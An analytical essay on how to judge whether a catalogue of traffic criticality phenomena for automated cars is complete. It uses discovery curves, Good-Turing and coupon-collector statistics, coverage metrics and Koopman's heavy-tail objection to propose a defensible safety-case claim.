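Analysts could collect and revise phenomena forever, so they need a rule for when to stop. The flowchart by Neurohr and colleagues has no final step, because each pass leads to the next phenomenon. But analysts who follow it check whether each candidate's association with criticality is sufficient and whether an existing causal relation already explains it. Combined with VVM's assumption of a growing information basis, these checks imply that analysts can stop when they keep adding knowledge and data but no longer find a candidate that is sufficiently associated with criticality and still unexplained.

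The rule works only if the information basis keeps growing. Neurohr's test for convergence is whether all phenomena in the data are explained. This is not enough by itself, because an analyst could explain every phenomenon in ten accident reports and still find a new one in the eleventh.

### From the stopping rule to a discovery curve

To apply the rule, an analyst can plot the number of different phenomena found so far against the number of cases examined. Ecologists use the same kind of curve to judge whether they have recorded most of the species in a forest. For criticality phenomena, the procedure could be as follows:

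1. Choose a unit for the cases, such as one accident or one recorded conflict.
2. Fix the definitions, the level of detail, the criticality metric and its threshold. A stricter threshold or broader entries would flatten the curve without any change in traffic.
3. Go through the cases and count each phenomenon the first time it appears, provided that it passes both questions in the flowchart.
4. Shuffle the cases many times and average the resulting curves, because a single curve depends on which cases happened to come first. Keep the curve in the original order as well, since a late rise may come from something new on the roads, such as electric scooters.

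In this invented example, reviewers examine 1,000 recorded conflicts and name the one phenomenon that best explains each:

| Conflicts examined | Different phenomena so far | Phenomena seen exactly once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38 | 17 |
| 250 | 52 | 15 |
| 500 | 61 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 68 | 8 |

The reviewers found 38 phenomena in the first 100 conflicts but only seven new ones in the last 500. The curve of total phenomena found has nearly levelled off, but its shape alone does not show how many phenomena are still missing.

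### The chance of seeing one rare phenomenon

If a phenomenon is present in a share *p* of all cases, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* independent cases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. VVM's analysis of the GIDAS accident database covered 12,997 accident cases. A phenomenon present in one of 10,000 cases would appear among them with this probability:

1 − 0.9999^12,997 ≈ 0.73

More than a quarter of such phenomena would therefore be missing from the data. If 12,997 is a weighted total and the analysts searched 15,417 accidents, the probability that such a phenomenon appears in the data rises to 79%.

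The analysts would need ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing the phenomenon at least once. The GIDAS teams aim to investigate about 2,000 accidents a year, and about 40% of the accidents in the database met the study's conditions. At that rate, increasing the sample from 15,417 to 30,000 would take about 18 years, and traffic would change in that time.

A single appearance is rarely enough to recognise a phenomenon, let alone estimate its association with criticality. If analysts need at least five examples, they must examine about 92,000 cases to have a 95% chance of finding them.

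If a phenomenon does not appear in *n* cases, the analyst can be 95% confident that its frequency is below about 3/*n*. For 15,417 accidents, this limit is about one in 5,100.

### The coupon collector's problem

Finding all the phenomena in a catalogue takes longer than finding any particular one. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem. Someone buys packets that each contain one picture of a football player and wants to know how many packets it takes to complete the set.

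If there are *N* equally likely pictures and the collector already has *k* of them, the next packet contains a new one with probability (*N* − *k*)/*N*. The average wait for a new picture is therefore *N*/(*N* − *k*) packets. Adding up the waits gives the average for the whole set:

N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

Analysts could search for 116 phenomena in GIDAS. Finding that many types takes about 619 draws on average, with about 80 for the first 58 types and 539 for the other 58. The last type alone takes an average of 116 draws. Even when all types are equally common, the discovery curve therefore flattens long before every type has been found.

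An accident in the GIDAS study contains six phenomena on average, so 619 draws correspond to only about 100 accidents. But in real traffic some phenomena are far rarer than others, and the rarest ones determine how many draws it takes to see every type. With 115 common types and one that makes up one in 10,000 draws, it takes about 10,000 draws on average. With ten types that rare, it takes about 29,000.

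### Estimating the share not yet seen

These calculations require the frequency of each phenomenon, which nobody knows for phenomena that nobody has found. The Good-Turing estimate avoids this problem. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing. It uses only the number of types seen exactly once:

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of observations

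If an analyst removes one observation from the data, its type is new to the remaining data only if no other observation has that type. The share of observations whose type occurs only once is therefore a good estimate of how often the next observation will be of a new type.

In the example above, the estimate is 17/100 = 17% after 100 conflicts, 6% after 250, 2.4% after 500 and 0.8% after 1,000. About eight of the next 1,000 conflicts would thus involve a phenomenon that the reviewers had not recorded. A project could use the estimate as a stopping rule, for example by continuing until it is below 0.1%.

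The 0.8% could consist of eight phenomena that each explain one in 1,000 conflicts, or 80 that each explain one in 10,000. The statistician Anne Chao's estimator gives a lower limit for the number of missing phenomena by squaring the number seen exactly once and dividing by twice the number seen exactly twice. If the reviewers had seen five phenomena exactly twice, at least 8² / (2 × 5) = 6.4, or about six, would be missing.

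When a case can contain several phenomena, as in GIDAS, the same division gives the average number of new phenomena in the next case. Both forms of the estimate measure how often new phenomena appear, not how dangerous they are. An unseen phenomenon that accounts for one conflict in 10,000 could still account for a large share of the deaths.

### The Munich test for scenario types

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, apply the coupon collector's problem to scenario types, such as a lane change or a cut-in. Three of the four researchers worked at the Technical University of Munich. Their test has four steps:

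1. Assign every recorded scenario to a type and calculate how often each type occurs.
2. Add an imaginary undiscovered type with an assumed frequency, and scale down the other frequencies so that they all add up to 1.
3. Simulate random draws until every type, including the imaginary one, has appeared. Repeat this many times to find the number of draws that is enough in 95% or 99% of the simulations.
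4. Compare this number with the data. If the recordings contain more scenarios than that and no new type has turned up, stop collecting.

They tried the test on four sets of frequencies. One came from American driving data with six scenario types, and the other three were invented. The table gives results for two of the invented sets:

| Known types | Frequency of the imaginary type | Scenarios needed (95%) | Scenarios needed (99%) |
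|---|---|---|---|
| 45, none below 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,001 | 4,594 |
| 45, none below 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,312 | 46,561 |
| 45, none below 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 333,595 | 512,982 |
| 30, half of them very rare | 1 in 1,000 | 46,007 | 62,250 |
| 30, half of them very rare | 1 in 10,000 | 47,876 | 63,862 |
| 30, half of them very rare | 1 in 100,000 | 299,600 | 458,658 |

The set with 45 types represents 50,000 motorway scenarios. This is enough to rule out, at the 99% level, a missing type that occurs in one in 10,000 scenarios. Ruling out a type ten times rarer would require about ten times as many scenarios.

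Hauer and colleagues conclude that the number of known types hardly matters if the imaginary type is much rarer than all of them. The simulation is then unnecessary, because the formula for a single rare phenomenon gives almost the same results. It gives 2,995 scenarios for a frequency of one in 1,000 and 29,956 for one in 10,000. For one in 100,000 it gives 299,572, so the published figure of 333,595 is about 11% too high for no apparent reason.

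For the set with 30 types, the test requires 46,007 scenarios, although a missing type with a frequency of one in 1,000 would appear within about 3,000 with 95% probability. The simulation also requires the very rare known types to appear again, even though the analyst has already seen them. The simple formula is better for checking only for a missing type.

The 99% is the probability that the data would contain a further type of the given frequency if one existed. Hauer and colleagues interpret it as the probability that no such type exists. That probability also depends on how likely further types were before anyone looked at the data.

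### More categories require more data

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the Munich test to real recordings. They used highD, a drone dataset of German motorways, and cut it into three-second scenarios with up to nine vehicles each. A neural network sorted 9,841 of these scenarios into groups of similar ones. The researchers set the maximum number of groups at 64, 128 and 256, although the network used only 253 in the last case. The table shows how many scenarios the test then required at the 95% level:

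| Categories | Missing category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

At a frequency of one in 1,000, the 9,841 scenarios would be enough for 64 categories but not for 128. At one in 100,000, the number of categories makes no clear difference.

The Munich set with 30 types behaved in the same way as the data of Roßberg and colleagues, because half of its types were very rare. Roßberg and colleagues nevertheless see a contradiction with the Munich finding that the number of known types does not matter. Dividing the same scenarios into more categories leaves fewer in each. If a category contains only one of the 9,841 scenarios, the simulation needs about 29,500 draws (3 × 9,841) to find it again with 95% probability. The result for 128 categories is almost exactly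 this number, so at least one of them probably contained only one scenario.

The result still matters because categories with only one scenario also raise the Good-Turing estimate. The finer the division, the more likely it is that the next scenario will not fit any existing category. An advantage of finer categories is that their scenarios are more similar. Scenarios within each category were more alike with 253 categories than with 64, although the network predicted lane changes no more accurately. Roßberg and colleagues did not find a measure that identifies the best number of categories.

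The researchers describe their results as approximations because they stopped at 100,000 simulations, while the intended precision would have required trillions. They also selected about equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes, and scenarios without a lane change. Lane changes are much rarer on a real motorway, so the category frequencies do not represent ordinary traffic. The researchers chose the number of categories in advance, so they could not use the network to determine how many kinds of scenario exist.

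### Whether enough driving data exist

Even when no new phenomena appear, the data may contain too few examples of a known one. De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, developed a measure for this problem. They tried it on about 2,800 braking manoeuvres that did not end in a full stop, taken from 60 hours of driving by 20 people. They described each manoeuvre by its average deceleration, reduction in speed and final speed.

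From these values they estimated a smooth probability distribution, which shows how common each combination is. They then estimated how far this distribution was likely to be from the true one. The measure is the expected squared difference, added up over all combinations, so a smaller value means more complete data. It fell as the number of manoeuvres *n* grew, approximately according to these formulas:

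- 0.019 × n^(−0.18) if all three values may depend on each other
- 0.017 × n^(−0.26) if deceleration is independent of the two speed values

Reducing the measure to 0.003 would require about 28,000 manoeuvres under the more cautious assumption, but only 800 if deceleration is independent. The 2,800 manoeuvres are therefore either a tenth of the number needed or more than three times that number.

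For ordinary driving, de Gelder and colleagues consider a value of 0.01 sufficient, but analysing edge cases requires about 0.001. Extending the formulas to 0.001 gives about 54,000 manoeuvres if independence is assumed and roughly 13 million if it is not. At the rate in the data, recording that many would take about 1,200 or 270,000 hours of driving, respectively. This extrapolation is very rough, but it shows that studying rare combinations through ordinary driving requires a great deal of data.

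For occlusion, analysts could use this method to decide whether they have enough data on the speeds and distances of hidden pedestrians. It does not help them find a phenomenon missing from the catalogue. De Gelder and colleagues leave the corresponding question, whether any scenario classes are missing, to future work. They compare it to the "unseen species problem" in statistics, which the Good-Turing and Chao estimates address.

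Hartjen, Philipp and colleagues propose in *Classification of Driving Maneuvers in Urban Traffic for Parametrization of Test Scenarios* that a set of scenarios would be suitable for one part of the testing once it covers an agreed percentage of urban traffic. Engineers could check the percentage with recordings from test drives. The Good-Turing estimate fits this purpose because it gives the unseen share of traffic, and subtracting that from 100% gives the share covered.

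Their catalogue has 22 manoeuvres, counting turns and lane changes in different directions separately. Some describe the vehicle's own speed, such as accelerating, and others describe its relation to the road or to other vehicles. The speed manoeuvres saturate almost at once, because the definitions assign one of them to every vehicle at every moment.

The details take much longer to saturate. Hartjen and colleagues examined a T-junction on Volkswagen's factory grounds in Wolfsburg, where the test car turns left across oncoming traffic. They needed 13 values to describe how an oncoming vehicle turns right or drives straight on, including its path, speed and timing. A recording can therefore contain every manoeuvre in the catalogue and still lack the fast, late turn that an automated vehicle would fail to predict.

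### Why a curve can flatten too early

Broad categories have the same effect as the speed manoeuvres. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) gives the example of two categories, driving on a motorway and driving on any other road. A dataset that includes both reaches full coverage immediately. In a catalogue of phenomena, an entry such as "adverse environmental condition" would include hail, fog and flooded lanes, so none of them would count as new.

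VVM's stopping rule is vulnerable to this problem because a candidate doesn't count as new if an existing causal relation explains it, and a vague relation can seem to explain almost anything. Analysts can check for this by drawing separate curves for general and specific entries. If only the general curve is flat, the catalogue has converged only for general entries. Analysts should also reread a random sample of the cases assigned to each broad entry to check whether they have the same cause and call for the same response.

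A curve can also level off because one data source contains no more new phenomena. Analysts could not search for 50 of VVM's first 166 candidates in GIDAS, and adding more accidents of the same kind would not change that. What a data source contains also depends on location. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) compares about 120 hours of driving in Boston with a similar amount in Singapore. Most of the combinations of traffic elements it examined were more common in Singapore, where each occurred more than 2,000 times on average, compared with fewer than 1,000 in Boston. But the Boston data contained more combinations in which the car approaches a crossing. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of the mountains.

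Analysts can test whether new phenomena have stopped appearing by holding back an entire source. They could build the catalogue from traffic law, expert sessions and accident records, and open the fleet recordings only when the curve of new phenomena is flat. If the recordings then yield a dozen new phenomena, the curve flattened only because the earlier sources were exhausted. Holding back a random tenth of the accident records would not work, because it would have the same gaps as the rest. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) describes software that lists combinations of features missing from recorded drives, and analysts could use such software to choose where to record next.

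All the formulas above assume that the cases are independent, but cases in traffic recordings seldom are. The program Westhofen and colleagues used recognised phenomena 114,922 times, but at only four junctions. If a parked van hides a pedestrian for ten seconds, the program counts the same occlusion in ten scenes.

Suppose a dangerous arrangement of tram rails exists at one junction in 100. An analyst with 12,000 scenes from different, randomly chosen junctions would almost certainly see it. If the scenes came from only four junctions, the chance of seeing it would be 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 4%. The Good-Turing estimate would not reveal this problem, because it relies on the number of phenomena seen exactly once, and a phenomenon that appears in ten successive scenes is no longer one of them. The estimated unseen share can therefore fall to nearly zero after a few minutes of recording.

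Analysts should therefore count junctions, days or separate conflicts instead of scenes. In the Aachen recordings, strong braking appeared at only one of the four junctions. Counting by junction gives an estimate of at least one new phenomenon for every four further junctions. Four junctions are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result does not suggest saturation.

The curve of new phenomena also flattens when reviewers stop noticing them. After 900 accident reports, reviewers may be tired or may look only for phenomena already on their list. To test this, a lead analyst can secretly remove ten known phenomena from the list and count how many the reviewers propose again. If they propose six, they recognise about 60% of the phenomena in the reports. Seeing a phenomenon that occurs in one in 10,000 cases would then require 30,000 / 0.6 = 50,000 cases instead of 30,000.

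Another check is to have a second team examine the same material without seeing the list. The overlap between the teams gives an estimate of the total, by a method that biologists use to count animals they catch, mark and release. In an invented example, one team finds 60 phenomena, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists:

estimated total = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

Together the teams have found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 phenomena, so about five are missing. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all phenomena are equally easy to find. Two teams of sensor engineers would probably notice and overlook the same things, so their lists would overlap too much and the estimated total would be too low. The second team should therefore include people with different experience, such as cyclists or driving instructors.

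### What VVM has published

VVM appears to have claimed saturation without publishing a discovery curve. Its two public totals, 166 candidates and later 299 phenomena, do not form such a curve because only the second includes sensor-related phenomena.

The review by Neurohr and colleagues cites several of its own sections as evidence for the two working assumptions, including those on the GIDAS search and the phenomenon database. The database's 299 entries show that the list was manageable at that time, but not that it had stopped growing. The GIDAS search shows that many known phenomena leave traces in accident data, but it could not discover new ones. It found 94 accidents without a listed phenomenon, which is its closest result to a measure of convergence. To use this as a sign of convergence, VVM would have to show how the share of such accidents changes as the data and the list grow.

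Babisch and colleagues published the full table of accidents and phenomena, so other researchers could at least plot how quickly the 116 known phenomena appear. That curve cannot rise above 116, even if new phenomena arise in traffic. It would still show how many phenomena occur in only one or two accidents, and therefore how well GIDAS captures rare ones.

Newer accidents would allow a better test. GIDAS has grown from 38,571 accidents at the time of the study to more than 42,000. If the share of urban accidents involving a car has stayed the same, about 1,400 of the new ones fall within VVM's operational domain. Reviewers could read these without seeing the catalogue, then compare their findings with it. If they found no unlisted phenomena, and could be relied on to notice any, VVM could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 470 such accidents involves one.

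## What can be claimed about the completeness of a catalogue

A safety case needs a statement about the catalogue as a whole, because a car can handle every listed phenomenon and still fail at one that nobody listed. In his 2021 talk, Neurohr worded this statement as "we identified and analyzed the relevant CP [criticality phenomena] in the OD [operational domain]". Two years later, Neurohr and colleagues stated that they claimed only saturation, not completeness, and that saturation can make a safety case much more rigorous.

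### From saturation to a safety claim

Written out in full, the argument from saturation to a safe vehicle needs six premises:

1. Only a limited number of phenomena are relevant, few enough for analysts to manage (A1).
2. Each relevant phenomenon leaves traces in the growing information basis (A2).
3. Analysts recognise these traces.
4. Analysts have kept adding information, and new phenomena have stopped appearing.
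5. The traffic that the vehicle will meet resembles the traffic in the information basis.
6. The vehicle handles the listed phenomena, including the combinations in which they occur.

Neurohr and colleagues accept that nobody can formally prove the two working assumptions, A1 and A2. They consider both quite likely to hold in some form, depending on what the analyst means by "manageable" and "relevant". That dependence makes A1 hard to refute, because an analyst can shorten any list by raising the threshold for relevance. VVM's 299 entries are manageable, but they can be combined into about 4.4 million triples, so A1 can hold for single phenomena and still fail for combinations.

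The evidence for A2 depends on which data the analysts have. Of VVM's first 166 candidates, 50 left no searchable trace in the GIDAS accident database, so an analyst using only GIDAS would have missed 30% of the list. At least one expert knew of each of the 50, so A2 holds for these candidates if expert knowledge counts as part of the information basis. But it then holds trivially, because any phenomenon that somebody can name has left a trace somewhere. A more informative test would take phenomena that a new source has just revealed and check whether older sources already contained unnoticed traces of them.

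Adding sources helps less when they miss the same phenomena. If three sources each missed 30% of the phenomena independently, together they would miss only 0.3³ = 2.7%. In practice their gaps overlap, so together they miss more. For example, neither accident records nor drone footage contains the friction coefficient.

The premises about recognition and saturation have less support. VVM has published no test of how reliably its analysts notice an unlisted phenomenon, and the preliminary saturation data that Neurohr and colleagues cite concern driving manoeuvres. Traffic also changes, so a claim of saturation holds only while somebody keeps updating the information basis. Tests of the vehicle are needed to show whether it handles the phenomena.

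### Complete for one database

In 2018, Damm and Galbas proposed a narrower kind of completeness, relative to a single database. They call a set of hazards complete for a database at confidence level *cl* if the probability of having missed a factor is less than *cl*. A factor counts only if it is observable in the database and contributed to an accident in it. Despite its name, *cl* is an upper limit on the probability of error, so 0.01 is stricter than 0.05.

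A factor belongs in the set if it is necessary for some type of accident in the database, meaning that no recorded situation without it led to an accident of that type. Analysts, or learning algorithms, build the set by looking for counterexamples. With occlusion, the search could go like this:

1. Start with a known hazard, such as "pedestrian on the carriageway".
2. Look for cases that it does not explain. In many recordings a pedestrian is on the carriageway and the car stops in time, so this hazard alone does not explain why other cars hit someone.
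3. Compare the two groups and refine the hazard. If the pedestrians in the accidents came into view too late, the new entry is "pedestrian hidden until the car can no longer stop".
4. Repeat until the set explains every type of accident in the database at the chosen level.

The result depends on how the analyst divides accidents into types. Occlusion is necessary for the type "car hits pedestrian who stepped out from behind an obstruction", but not for the broader type "car hits pedestrian", because drivers also hit pedestrians in full view. However, an analyst who defines the narrower type has already thought of occlusion.

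The restriction to observable factors matters even more, because a hazard set could be complete for GIDAS and still omit all 50 candidates that cannot be observed in GIDAS, or be complete for a summer's recordings and omit ice. Damm and Galbas say that their guarantee applies only while real driving matches the probability distributions in the database, so it does not cover a city with different hazards or with the same hazards in very different proportions. They left the rigorous proof of the procedure to a companion paper. Neurohr and colleagues report no value of *cl* for VVM's catalogue.

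### Complete by construction

Engineers can divide traffic into classes that leave no gaps, instead of collecting data until nothing new appears. Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, do this with a "scenario concept", a set of scenario categories with their definitions and relations. They treat completeness as a yes-or-no property, unlike coverage, which is a matter of degree. A concept is sufficiently complete for a use case if it adequately captures all relevant driving situations.

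They build their concept in several steps:

1. Cut each drive into stretches of road, such as a junction, a roundabout or a street between junctions. A scenario begins when the car enters the stretch and ends when it leaves.
2. Describe how the car relates to each other road user by means of base scenarios, such as following a vehicle. An ontology generates these by combining abstract properties, and properties of the same kind exclude each other.
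3. Combine base scenarios when several road users are involved.
4. Add infrastructure, weather and digital information, and take less important details from recordings of real traffic.

The guarantee is logical. If the properties allow for every possible relation between two road users, each encounter must fall into some base scenario. Similarly, every number is negative, zero or positive, so nobody needs to collect numbers to check that these three classes are enough.

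To test whether the properties do this, Glasmacher and colleagues broke the goal "the scenario concept is complete" into smaller goals and tried to refute each one. For the goal that the base scenarios are complete, they tested the counter-hypothesis that some are missing by searching the inD drone recordings from Aachen for a moment that fitted no base scenario. The software found 59,253 base scenarios, and every second contained at least one. The detection rules had to describe each class positively, because a class such as "everything that is not a vehicle" would have included any unknown object and made the test meaningless.

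This is good evidence that the classes fit the movements at four junctions. But the assumptions remove much of what matters for a catalogue of phenomena. Glasmacher and colleagues assume a system that reacts only to the movements of other road users, and leave out perception. A car approaching a crossing while a pedestrian steps onto it is therefore the same base scenario whether or not a van hides the pedestrian. They also assume that the six-layer model can describe every element of a scenario, but neither occlusion nor the friction coefficient belongs to any of its layers. A detailed treatment of the other layers remains future work.

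Glasmacher and colleagues point out that argument alone cannot reveal unforeseen scenarios, and that a concept can become incomplete when new types of road user appear. The way a scheme is constructed can guarantee that every encounter has a place in it, but data and experts are still needed to identify the encounter's dangerous features.

### Why 100% coverage can leave phenomena out

Coverage metrics measure how much of a defined set the data or tests contain. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp tried several on the highD motorway recordings. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car. Software then extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, such as a cut-in or a braking lead vehicle.

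One metric uses tags, which are labels such as "truck", "much slower" or "changing lane to the left". It measures whether each tag occurs at least *n* times in each category:

coverage(*n*) = Σ min(*n*, number of scenarios with this tag in this category) / (*n* × tags × categories)

With 18 tags and 10 categories, there are 180 combinations. For *n* = 10, coverage was 100%, because even the rarest combination occurred 12 times. For *n* = 20, four combinations were short by a total of 23 examples, so coverage was (3,600 − 23) / 3,600 = 99.4%.

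Another metric is the share of recorded time that belongs to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the remaining time, either no other vehicle fitted any of the 10 categories or there was no other vehicle. The researchers note that adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise the share to 100%. This increase would require no additional recordings and would provide no new information about danger.

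A third metric gives the share of nearby vehicles that have a main role in at least one scenario. For vehicles ahead in the same lane, it reached 100% within 10 metres but not within 15 metres. In a traffic jam, the second vehicle ahead can be within 15 metres, and no category included it. The metric did expose this omission because the researchers had defined the relevant vehicles by their position rather than by the categories they were checking.

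All these percentages have a denominator fixed in advance. If a catalogue has 299 phenomena and the tests contain all of them, coverage is 100%, whether traffic contains 299 relevant phenomena or 3,000. Phenomena missing from the catalogue are not counted, so they do not lower the result. In the highD experiment, none of the 18 tags describes weather, road surface or visibility, and none of the categories involves a pedestrian. The 100% coverage of tags is therefore correct even if the data contain no hidden pedestrian.

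In *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) review six kinds of metrics and find that the literature discusses completeness the least and has no agreed definition of it. They use the word to mean the depth of a scenario description, for instance whether it includes the speeds and lighting that a simulator needs. Anyone who calls a catalogue "complete" in a safety case must therefore define the word.

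The review also explains why the known metrics fall short. Those that can realistically reach 100% require a list of states, regions or tags before testing begins. Metrics that track how new data change what is already known do not need such a list, but without a known total they give no percentage, and engineers have trouble deciding what value is good enough. An intermediate approach estimates the total by extending the curve of the data collected so far, which gives a percentage but reaches 100% only with infinite data.

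### The objection from rare events

Suppose that a catalogue looks full by every measure above. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued since 2018 that the remaining danger may still be large, because rare events are individually negligible but extremely numerous. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles:

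| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion test miles | All, about 10 times each | 1% |
| Result of fixing every kind seen | With luck, no surprises left | One surprise every 1.01 million miles |

If failures come from many different kinds of rare event, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand repairs would improve the car by only 1%. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's summary of a position paper, concludes that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by test driving and fixing each failure as it occurs.

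A curve of new phenomena would reveal this extreme case, because almost every surprise would be of a new kind. A mixture of common and rare phenomena is harder to detect. In an invented example, 100 common phenomena explain 99% of conflicts, and 100,000 rare ones explain the other 1%. Reviewers examine 1,000 conflicts and find the 100 common phenomena and about 10 rare ones. The last 500 conflicts add only about five entries, so the list looks nearly complete. The estimated share of conflicts explained by unseen phenomena is 1%, which is correct. But if the rare conflicts are 20 times as likely to cause a serious injury, because nobody prepared the car for them, they account for 0.01 × 20 / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99) ≈ 17% of serious injuries. Another 1,000 conflicts would add about 10 entries and leave more than 99.9% of the rare phenomena undiscovered.

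Tech Brew (2026) describes edge cases as theoretically infinite in variety and still a barrier to the widespread use of driverless cars. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticise industry safety standards for focusing on specific, identified hazards even though driverless cars operate in an open world.

A saturated catalogue is strong evidence if most of the risk comes from a few hundred phenomena, but not if a substantial part comes from the tail. The catalogue alone cannot show which is the case. Koopman's figures cannot either, because they are assumptions chosen for illustration, and his 2018 slides put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution".

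### How far the replies go

VVM replies mainly by abstracting from individual situations to the phenomena that make them up. The 16 phenomena in the fatal accident that Schoenawa and Neurohr describe may never occur together again, but all of them were on the list. Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise could also be combinations of a few hundred known factors. Koopman wrote in 2018 that generalising from observed data to classes of unusual situations will help.

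But being able to describe a situation does not mean that the car can handle it. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign. The person, pole and sign are all ordinary, but the correct behaviour depends on how they are related.

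Abstractions drawn from human traffic can also be misleading when applied to a machine. VVM's list includes dark clothing, which makes pedestrians hard for drivers to see. But Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

Another reply is to estimate the remaining risk instead of demanding a full list. Koopman agrees that safety requires catching only enough edge cases that people are willing to accept the rest. For known phenomena, engineers can estimate this risk efficiently. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains that random tests cover almost entirely safe cases and produce too few failures for a confident estimate. Engineers can instead test abrupt braking by the vehicle ahead 100 times as often as it happens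 in traffic, and count each resulting collision as a hundredth of a collision. This works only if they know which phenomena to test more often.

The available evidence about unlisted phenomena is the distance driven without an accident, which counts whether or not a phenomenon has been catalogued. However, at its October 2025 pace, Waymo's fleet would have to drive for nearly three years without a critical accident to show with 95% confidence that such accidents happen less than once per 100 million miles.

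Developers can also restrict where and how the car drives. Excluding snow or fast roads removes whole groups of phenomena, including some that nobody has listed. Reducing the speed from 50 to 30 km/h cuts both the braking distance and the energy of an impact by 64%, whatever appears in front of the car. The advantage of this reply over the others is that it does not depend on recognising the danger in advance. But the conditions a car meets can differ from those it was designed for, and De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp list measuring this difference as future research. Restricting the area also does not keep out strange objects or unusual behaviour.

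Finally, companies can monitor cars in service and revise the catalogue after each new event. This works for phenomena that a fleet encounters every few months, but does little about kinds of surprise that each occur once in 100 billion miles, since each would probably cause an accident before anyone had listed it. Koopman adds that retraining may fail to remove a known problem, and cites a March 2026 report on an unsuccessful attempt to teach Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

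The car therefore needs a safe response to situations it cannot interpret, such as slowing down and contacting a remote assistant. Koopman considers such assistants indispensable outside tightly limited conditions. The car must first detect that it needs help, which is difficult because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant then has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve the problem, and avoid mistakes.

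### A claim that the evidence can carry

A defensible claim about the whole catalogue names its version, its domain and its sources, and gives the conditions under which it expires. A project that has measured its discovery curve could add a figure, for example that an estimated 0.8% of further conflicts from the same sources would involve an unlisted phenomenon. VVM has published no such estimate, so a developer who uses its catalogue could write:

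The catalogue of 31 March 2022 contains 299 phenomena for automated passenger cars with cameras, radar and lidar in German cities. Analysts searched the GIDAS accident database for 116 of the first 166 candidates and found at least one of them in 99.3% of the selected urban accidents. For phenomena that cannot be identified in GIDAS, the catalogue relies mainly on expert judgement. We do not claim that the catalogue contains every relevant phenomenon or that new ones have stopped appearing. To limit the risk from unlisted phenomena, we restrict the vehicle's speed and operating area, test its response to situations it cannot interpret, and monitor it in service. We review our claim about completeness every year and after any incident or change that triggers a revision of the catalogue, and the claim does not apply to the changed conditions until that review is finished.
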